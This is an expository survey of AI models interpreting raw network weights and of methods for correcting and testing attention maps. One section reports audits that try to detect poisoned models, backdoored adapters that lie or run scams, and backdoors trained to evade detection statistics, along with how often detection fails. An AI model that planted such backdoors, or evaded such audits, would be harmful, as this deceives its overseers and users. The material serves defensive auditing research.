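Astra's identification of copying heads is the best-supported result from reading weights. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the four middle layers of small text models, without the embedding or unembedding. Astra multiplied the heads' matrices together, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their eigenvalue test for copying, although nobody had mentioned that method. The heads it listed matched the measured ones exactly in all three models. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the experiments by strength of evidence and singles this one out for that exact match. Maier is less impressed by Astra's identification of the training languages. Its answers were all correct, but it chose from only three candidates and gave confidences of 0.48 to 0.62.

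Kundu trained three similar models, one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and questioned Claude about them 15 times. Claude listed the true copying head every time, though often with extra heads. When asked for the language, it answered "English" all 15 times, so it was right only about the English model. Claude's measurements included a useful clue, since the Python model seemed to distinguish 75 to 100 characters and the others 26 to 38, but Claude interpreted each figure as a sign of English.

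It makes sense that the heads were easier to identify than the language. A copying head has much the same structure whatever text the model was trained on, and matrix products can reveal it. Identifying the language requires knowing which internal direction represents which character, and the researchers had removed the matrices that contain this information.

In the sycophancy experiments, Astra had to say which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user even when the user was wrong. Astra failed in all four attempts with the weights and Python, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see where the models attended in texts it chose. Maier points out that guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

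Claude succeeded from the weights alone in all six of Kundu's runs. It reasoned that a sycophantic model has to repeat the answer the user suggested. Kundu had supplied the embedding and the vocabulary, so Claude could calculate how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". Many of the fine-tuning questions used such labels, which made the difference unusually easy to see. The six runs covered only three pairs, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the evidence is closer to three correct guesses than to six.

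Claude's explanations were better when it could see attention patterns. Kundu tested on 200 new prompts whether the heads Claude named attend much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. All six answers based on attention patterns passed, and all six based on weights alone failed. But the weights-only answers were claims about what a head copies, which this test can't settle, and Kundu did not ablate the heads to check those claims.

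### Finding the poisoned model but not the poison

Takehi and colleagues proposed auditing as a use for weight reading but did not test it. Goworek and colleagues tested it by giving Astra the printed weights of two language models with 190 million weights each. They told Astra that one model was poisoned and did not let it run code. The poisoned model produces gibberish whenever its input contains a certain keyword.

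Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when poisoned text was mixed in throughout training. When the team instead trained the clean model a little further on poisoned text, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The first pair was easier because the two models were trained separately and differed everywhere, while the second pair differed only by small changes spread over all the weights.

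Astra misread the evidence even in the ten successes. It noticed that a few special tokens, which almost never occur in ordinary text, had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one, and it concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The tokens had probably appeared in the gibberish, which the team drew at random from the whole vocabulary. For the other poisoned model, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

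The team then tried adapters for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. Two gave the model harmless personalities, one of them a gloomy robot, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the runs reused the same four adapters, so they are not 32 independent tests. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 13 of 32 runs at one setting of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at another, about what guessing would produce.

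Astra did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. A real audit would also be harder, because the auditor would not know that exactly one of two models is bad and would often have no clean model for comparison.

### Why written networks turn back into code

Language models did much better on networks that a language model had written. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that plays Breakout, starting from zero weights and with no way to test it. Goworek and colleagues repeated this and gave the resulting network to Astra and Claude, which could analyse the weights with Python but not run the network. Each model wrote a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

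This worked because the network was a program to begin with. Astra first decided on a strategy of working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then gave each unit one step of it. The original MIT network uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that 99% of the weights in the networks Takehi and colleagues released for language tasks were exactly zero, and that most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

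Large weights also turn units into switches. To repair a network that drives a car up a hill, Claude wrote a unit that computes $\tanh(1000v)$ from the car's velocity $v$. The unit outputs $\tanh(10)$, which is 1 to eight decimal places, when $v$ is 0.01, and −1 when $v$ is −0.01, so one can replace it with the rule "1 if the car is moving right, −1 if it is moving left". With a weight of 0.08, the median in a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning, the unit would output about 0.0008 when $v$ is 0.01, and its output would change smoothly with velocity. A trained network adds up many such graded signals, and nearly all of its weights are nonzero, so there may be no short list of rules that gives the same answers.

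Many tasks have no short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, it averaged 49.6% accuracy, while a network of the same design reached 96.7% after training. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%.

The team decompiled only written networks, so it did not directly compare them with trained ones. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) provide better evidence in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved creating, changing or analysing small networks, and let it use code and run a network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 478 problems on networks whose weights came from a program. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on trained networks.

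In 228 of the failures, the answer also depended on how a network treats real data that Astra could not see, so trained weights were not the only difficulty. On trained networks where the answer did not depend on such data, Astra failed only 6% of the time. Weights alone don't reveal which inputs a network will receive, and Astra often guessed without checking. Language models are also getting better at this task quickly. On 30 of the problems, Astra solved 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29, although Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked problems that Astra did badly on, which exaggerates the gap.

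### Familiar datasets fill the gaps

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested where a language model's answers about weights come from when it works without code. Ahmed trained image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights, gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, and withheld the names of the datasets and classes.

Claude's arithmetic was often good. For example, it worked out from a stored variance that one network had stopped after three training steps. The variance starts at 1, and each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds a little from the new images, so values near 0.729 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) suggest three steps.

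Claude was much worse at saying what the numbers meant. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and saw that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 formed one group and the rest another. In the standard order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place but still named the outputs by the standard order, so it mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

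Claude also wrongly concluded that a network had been trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said that it classified photographs of animals. Claude had noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4 and decided that this output meant "frog", when it actually meant trees. Similarly, Kundu's image generators drew only circles, squares and triangles, but in 11 of 21 attempts Claude said that they drew handwritten digits.

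Ahmed tested one model, mostly with a single run per network. Claude had no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader, so a model that can run code might do better. The renumbering result is still hard to explain if Claude was following the features from the image to the outputs, because that would not require knowing the order of the features.

### Models trained to read weights

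In October 2026, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to interpret raw weights (*Weight Oracles*). The model receives each row of a weight matrix as if it were a word. Unlike the adapters that describe weight differences, it doesn't need an earlier version of the network it interprets.

Kabra and colleagues first taught the language model to calculate what a tiny transformer would output. When it had to calculate the feed-forward layer in one step, it got stuck at 45% accuracy. Ignoring that layer's weights gives 45.1%, so the model had learned a shortcut. It reached 99% on new networks once it did only the matrix multiplications and ordinary code did the remaining steps.

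They then trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. None of the networks it trained on had a backdoor, and they tested whether its answers could still separate backdoored networks from clean ones. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a random backdoored network is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The simple statistic combines measurements of the value and output matrices.

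| Backdoor | Simple statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to hide from such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much fainter | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The reader scored 0.81 across all four kinds of backdoor, and 0.93 in separate runs with only the standard first-position trigger. The statistic is as good as the reader on the backdoors that suit it but useless on the others, while the reader is fairly good on all of them. Kabra and colleagues did not check whether a smaller detector with the same training would do as well as a language model.

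The reader flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones. The networks in these tests have only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in full matrices will take too much compute beyond a few million weights.

### Controls for a claim of this kind

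Testing a language model on shuffled weights can show whether it is guessing. Goworek and colleagues tested two open-weight models that were right about equally often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases (39%), and Qwen3.8-27B named the game in 50 of 132 (38%). On shuffled weights, DeepSeek still got 4 of 14 right (29%), while Qwen dropped to 17 of 116 (15%). Only Qwen's result is good evidence that it used the weights. Shuffling is a crude control because it destroys all the structure in the weights at once. Useful additional controls are untrained networks, which Claude recognised in all ten of Kundu's tests, and rescaled copies that behave identically, like those of Cha and colleagues.

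The inputs should have no labels and no revealing layout. Kundu trained Atari networks that receive the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a board. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but largely by recalling published lists of what each byte means. It never recognised Ms. Pac-Man, for which it recalled no matching list. The number of inputs and outputs can also reveal a network's task or suggest the wrong one. When Kundu padded four control networks to 8 inputs and 4 outputs, Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, because that benchmark has the same number of each.

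Both the task and the networks should be new, so that the language model can't recall the answer. Takehi and colleagues published their networks with complete logs, which lets others check the work, but later models may have seen the answers. The files given to the model can also leak answers. In early versions of some problems by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, Astra tried to recover the random seed behind a network's starting weights and succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. Astra had passed one of these problems four times in five, but never passed it after they rebuilt it.

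Most of the original experiments had one to four attempts, too few to show whether the model could interpret weights reliably or had just been lucky. Even Kundu's 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 85%. Repeated attempts on one network tend to produce the same mistake, so testing several networks is better than making many attempts on one. Experimenters should also set strict marking rules beforehand. Kundu's rules gave Claude credit for recognising a circle when it had described a handwritten zero as "ring"-like.

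Finally, the language model should have to beat a simple calculation. For the board games, that calculation is Goedecke's heatmap. For Kundu's Atari networks, which have no board to draw, it is a list of the input bytes with the largest weight norms, and Claude singled out almost exactly the same bytes.

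## Correcting an attention map before reading it

An attention map is easier to read than a weight matrix because its rows and columns correspond to words, and because changes to the weights that preserve the model's function don't affect it. A large attention weight between two words can still mislead for several reasons, but a reader can correct for most of them before looking at the map.

### Most of the attention goes to the first token

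In a large model, a typical attention map has one bright column at the left and very little else. Many models place a start token, which has no meaning of its own, before every text, and most heads attend mainly to it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the start token received an average attention weight above 0.8 in 46% of the heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. A position that attracts this much attention regardless of the text is called an attention sink.

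Researchers had described similar behaviour by 2019, but the name "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to handle endless conversations without storing the keys and values of every past token, and tried keeping only the most recent ones. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when it kept the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, so the model needed some tokens from the start of the text, but it made little difference which tokens they were.

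Their explanation starts from softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and a head gives the first token a score of 8 and the others 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the first token gets 2,981/3,080, or about 97% of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches and scores 12, that token gets about 98% instead. But deleting the first token when no other token matches leaves the remaining 99 with about 1% each, and the head then copies a mix of irrelevant information into the residual stream.

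Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token has the smallest value vector in the text and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the role of softmax by training models whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion weights. They also showed how little the text matters. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3 on ordinary text, and 91% still did so on random tokens. (The much lower figure of 46% for the similar Llama 3.1 model comes largely from the stricter threshold, so a share of "sink heads" means little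 without one.)

### Where the sink comes from

The first token gets its high score from a few enormous values. In an early layer its vector in the residual stream becomes far longer than those of other tokens, with most of the length in a handful of coordinates. Normalisation then shrinks the vector, but the same coordinates still dominate it, so its key is nearly the same whatever the token is. A score depends on two lengths and an angle:

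$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short but points in much the same direction as the queries from other positions. For a query of length 10, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a dot product of 18, while a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 gives 10.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the enormous values back one step further. The first token can attend only to itself, so heads copy its value vector undiluted. Later positions receive averages of several value vectors, and averages vary less than the things they average. In Llama-2-7B, the undiluted vector strongly activates certain neurons in an early feed-forward layer, which write huge values to a few coordinates of the residual stream. (The super weight in LLaMA-7B produces a huge value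 in a similar way.)

Li and colleagues could create a sink at any position they chose. When they stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, that position became a new sink. Exaggerating how far its attention output differed from the average also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so a longer output vector is not enough on its own. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B, where the huge values arise in one layer and the sinks appear in the next.

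Barbero and colleagues think models learn sinks to prevent too much mixing. Every attention layer averages information from different positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they removed the start token. They also trained small models on the same amount of text cut into passages of different lengths. Sinks barely formed with passages of 128 tokens and were common with long ones, as expected if longer texts need more protection from mixing.

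### Removing the sink from the map

One can correct an attention map by deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rest of each row to add up to 1. If a head gives the sink 0.90 and three words 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the words end up with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But a head that gives the sink 0.10 and the same words 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 produces the same corrected row. The correction hides that the first head was nearly idle, unlike the second, so a corrected map should be shown with the share of attention removed.

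Finding the sink's column takes some care, because a token can attract a lot of attention for good reason. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. Sinks can also form at punctuation and, in BERT, at the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a passage.

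*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes sinks that are even easier to miss. In long solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 were ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Secondary sinks last for 2 to 22 layers, attract less attention than the start token, and usually form at words or symbols with little meaning. They were weak or absent in small Qwen2 models but prominent in the Qwen2-Math versions, which were trained further on a large amount of mathematics. Some other model families, including Code Llama, do not have them.

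On a map of such a solution, a sink might look like an important earlier step that the model keeps returning to. Wong and colleagues identify sinks by comparing each position's internal vector with that of the start token in the same layer. They count a position as a sink if the cosine similarity is above 0.95.

### Whether heads with strong sinks do anything

If a head attends to a sink because it contributes little, removing the head should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Removing a head with a very strong sink consistently changed accuracy little. Removing heads with weak sinks had more varied effects, including some clear drops, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads.

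They then removed the 12.5% of heads with the strongest sinks from Gemma-3-4B all at once, and its average on eight tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1%. Removing the same share of the model based on weight size lowered the average to 54.3%.

The heads still contribute something, though. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B in this way, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4% and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Some of Llama's early layers also have strong sinks, and removing heads there sometimes lowered accuracy, so strong sinks identify expendable heads more reliably in the later layers.

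Removing the sink may harm a model even where the heads are expendable. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start token before every passage, then tested it without the token. The sinks disappeared, and the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Removing the sink does more than take away one head's contribution, because every head that relied on the sink must then attend to something else.

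### Weighting attention by what the head copies

The size of a position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector the head copies from it. A position with an attention weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.05 makes a contribution of length 0.045. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 makes a contribution of length 0.5, about 11 times as large, but the attention map would show the first position as nine times as important as the second.

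Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole contribution. A head's output at position $i$ is a sum over the positions it attends to,

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models add to every value. The contribution of position $j$ is then

$$\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

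The vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would output if it attended to position $j$ alone. Unlike the value vector, it stays the same when the head's weights change without changing what the head computes. The value vector lengths reported in several studies of sinks are therefore less reliable.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT attends heavily to commas, full stops and the separator after each passage. By the new measure, these tokens contributed little because the vectors that heads copy from them are small. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ was −0.69, so heads tended to copy smaller vectors from it when they attended to it more. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

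The measure also showed that BERT copies shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, matching each English word to the German word with the largest contribution gave more accurate word pairs than matching by attention weight.

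The correction matters most for sinks and punctuation. Across all tokens, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically stayed within about 22% of the head's average, so two ordinary words with very different attention weights will usually keep their order after the correction.

The corrected map also leaves out direction, because it shows only the length of each contribution. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel, but the map would show both as large. Su and colleagues describe newer models in which a gate, computed from the input, can scale down attention. A head in such a model may have no sink and still pass on very little, so the correction has to include the gate too.

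### Small vectors that may still matter

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) argue in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* that one cannot ignore a position just because its vector is small. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, sound and text together, and removed its heads one at a time. Two heads gave the sink nearly the same average attention weight, 0.76 and 0.78. Removing one raised the model's combined score on two tests of hallucination by 1.36%, while removing the other lowered it by 3.91%.

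One suggestion is that the sink's value vector works as a shared bias. If nearly every position gives the sink an attention weight of about 0.8, the head adds roughly the same small vector at each one. Later layers could use this constant shift even though it is small.

In the most dramatic result, setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero made the heads stop attending to the sink, and accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the sink's own vector carries useful information, because the heads then had to attend to other tokens and copy from them, which would do harm even if the sink's vector carried none. A more direct test turned the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector, which improved all three scores, but by less than one point each.

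*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives another reason to measure sinks before discarding them. It describes a simple classifier trained to detect false answers from how much attention the strongest sinks receive in each head. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, many of which were in the generated answer rather than the prompt. These sinks contribute substantially to the heads' output, although the study did not test whether they cause false answers.

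These results are compatible with the finding that most heads with strong sinks are expendable on MMLU, since the models and tests were different. But they do mean that deleting the sink's column makes a map readable without establishing that the sink has no effect.

### Following information through several layers

Both corrections so far apply to a single layer. By the second layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so attention to a position is no longer attention to just the word there.

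Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces attention back to the original words. It first averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer into one matrix $W$. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, and rollout assumes that this accounts for half of the result:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices across layers adds up every route from a word to a later position.

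Take the words "dogs that bark" and a model with two layers. In the first layer, "that" gives "dogs" an attention weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the other two words attend only to themselves. In the second, "bark" gives "that" 0.9 and itself 0.1, and the others attend only to themselves. With a row for each word that attends and a column for each word that it attends to, the rollout is

$$A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.18 & 0.27 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

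The last row shows the values for "bark", which never attended to "dogs" directly. Rollout still assigns 0.18 to "dogs" because "bark" attended to "that", which already carried information from "dogs". Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities. It gives the route from "dogs" to "bark" a value of 0.4, the smaller of the two weights along it, instead of their product.

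They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To estimate how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and each kind of attention score, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

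| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention does best in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, and is almost useless by the third. Rollout's advantage did not carry over well to a second model, a small version of BERT that judges whether a text is favourable. In that model, the last-layer scores correlated with gradients at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

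### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores vector size and the feed-forward layers. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream for convenience, without any measurement to support it. Because all its numbers are positive, it can't show that a word counted against an answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for how the model's internal vectors change.

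*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that the original tests compared rollout only with measures from the same model, not with independent judgements of which words matter. It proposes a method that also uses gradients and estimates of each head's relevance, and produces a separate map for each possible answer.

Sinks cause a further problem in modern language models. Suppose that every position gives the first token an attention weight of 0.8 in every layer. After the equal split, each layer moves 40% of the weight on the other tokens to the first token, leaving 60%. After ten layers, only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, remains on the other tokens. This would look like a strong finding about the first token, but it would mostly reflect heads that were doing very little.

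Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that it would favour early words in models that process text from left to right, and suggested correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each word. This correction would not remove a sink, because a sink receives far more attention than the tokens just after it, even though nearly as many positions can attend to those tokens. Weighting attention by the length of the vector each head copies, before multiplying the layers' attention matrices together, would deal with sinks more directly.

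### Why a head attends where it does

Even a corrected map shows only where a head attended. To find out why, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention score into parts. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. If feature $i$ has direction $u_i$ and strength $\alpha_i$ at the position that attends, and feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ and strength $\beta_j$ at the position it attends to, then the part of the score that comes from features is

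$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\;\big(u_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,v_j^\top\big)$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a value of 0.5 in the brackets, a pair contributes 3 before the division by $\sqrt d$. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the head attend there. (In a rotary model, the formula also needs the rotation between the query and key matrices.)

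Kamath and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered "B", for 1945. It attended to option B, which explains very little unless we also know why it attended there. The largest terms paired a feature for answering a multiple-choice question, at the position just before the answer, with a "correct answer" feature at option B. The team tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it to another option, which changed the model's choice.

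Heads with the same attention pattern can also respond to opposite things. The model answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "no" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, some heads attend from the colour to "banana", but those that do so for "yellow" respond to a match between the two, and those that do so for "red" respond to a mismatch. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads made the first group attend less to "banana" and the second group attend more, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". A map averaged over all the heads would hide this difference.

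Splitting scores also helps when information has moved between positions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head that tends to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it. They gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

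In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head gave an attention weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh". The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature at "a". The word "a" itself was irrelevant, because an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at its position.

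When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08, which fits their explanation. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The mismatch therefore explains why the head puts little weight on "a" when the country is Zambia, but something else must contribute to the much higher weight for Ivory Coast.

The method explains scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to one option mainly because something lowered the scores of the rest. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms at those positions, but they cannot automatically pick out the important ones. The explanation also depends on the quality of the features. When they tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct answer, they could trace it back only to the error terms. *Decomposing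 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

Explaining individual cases may not reveal the general rule, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and one of its heads attends from the second to the first. For each year that Luger and colleagues examined, the largest terms paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried the years one after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

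## Testing whether attention explains an output

Correcting an attention map for sinks and vector lengths shows more accurately what a head copied, but the model's output may not depend on what the head copied. Testing this means changing something, such as the input words, the attention weights or the head, and checking whether the output changes. Researchers devised many of these tests in 2019, during a dispute that began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019).

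Most of the models in that dispute were recurrent networks that classified texts. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. These networks read in both directions, so each word's vector also held information about the surrounding words. An attention layer then averaged the vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Such a network usually has one attention map per text, and people often presented that map as the reason for the prediction.

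### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace expected a faithful attention map to agree with other measures of which words matter, such as the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records how far the prediction moves. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if both put the words in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

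For contrast, they also trained simple networks in which a word's vector holds no information about its neighbours. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the average differed between the two classes.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradients, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
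| Posts on baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is the ground truth, but on all but one dataset the two agreed with each other more than attention agreed with leave-one-out. The recurrent networks probably had a lower τ because they mix information between words before the attention layer, so attention to a word's vector is not attention to the word alone. Long texts also lower τ because they contain many irrelevant words, which are ranked in no meaningful order, but that should have lowered it for the simple networks too.

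Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights and left everything else in the network unchanged. First they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, which often changed the prediction very little. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention was mainly on "waste". With the weights they found, it was mainly on "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

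It is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction. Suppose the prediction depends on the weighted average of three numbers, one per word, and the numbers are −3, −3 and 1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −2.6, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

The search was less successful when a few words determined the output. For example, when a network had correctly inferred from a hospital note that a patient had diabetes, replacing its attention weights with very different ones usually changed the prediction.

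### Removing what the model attends to most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the vectors that matter most to the rest of the network, even if these don't correspond to the important words. To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

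Removing the most-attended vector nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two vectors usually had similar attention weights. But the changes were often tiny. In the recurrent networks that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of texts.

Removing one vector can leave the predicted class unchanged if several sentences support the same class. Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors in order, starting with the most attended, until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared attention with a random order and with an order based on gradients, which measure how much the decision would change if each attention weight changed slightly.

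The attention order often needed fewer removals to change the prediction than a random order, but usually more than the gradient order. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. Many predictions changed only after most of the text was removed, so even a correct ranking would have been too long to serve as an explanation. In networks without this mixing, predictions changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

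Serrano and Smith warn that this test does not transfer directly to language models. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so almost any change might alter its top prediction. It makes more sense to measure how far the probability of a particular answer falls.

### An explanation and the only explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted attention weights the network would never compute, and had chosen new ones for every text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search for these weights could adjust 179 of them to match a single output number.

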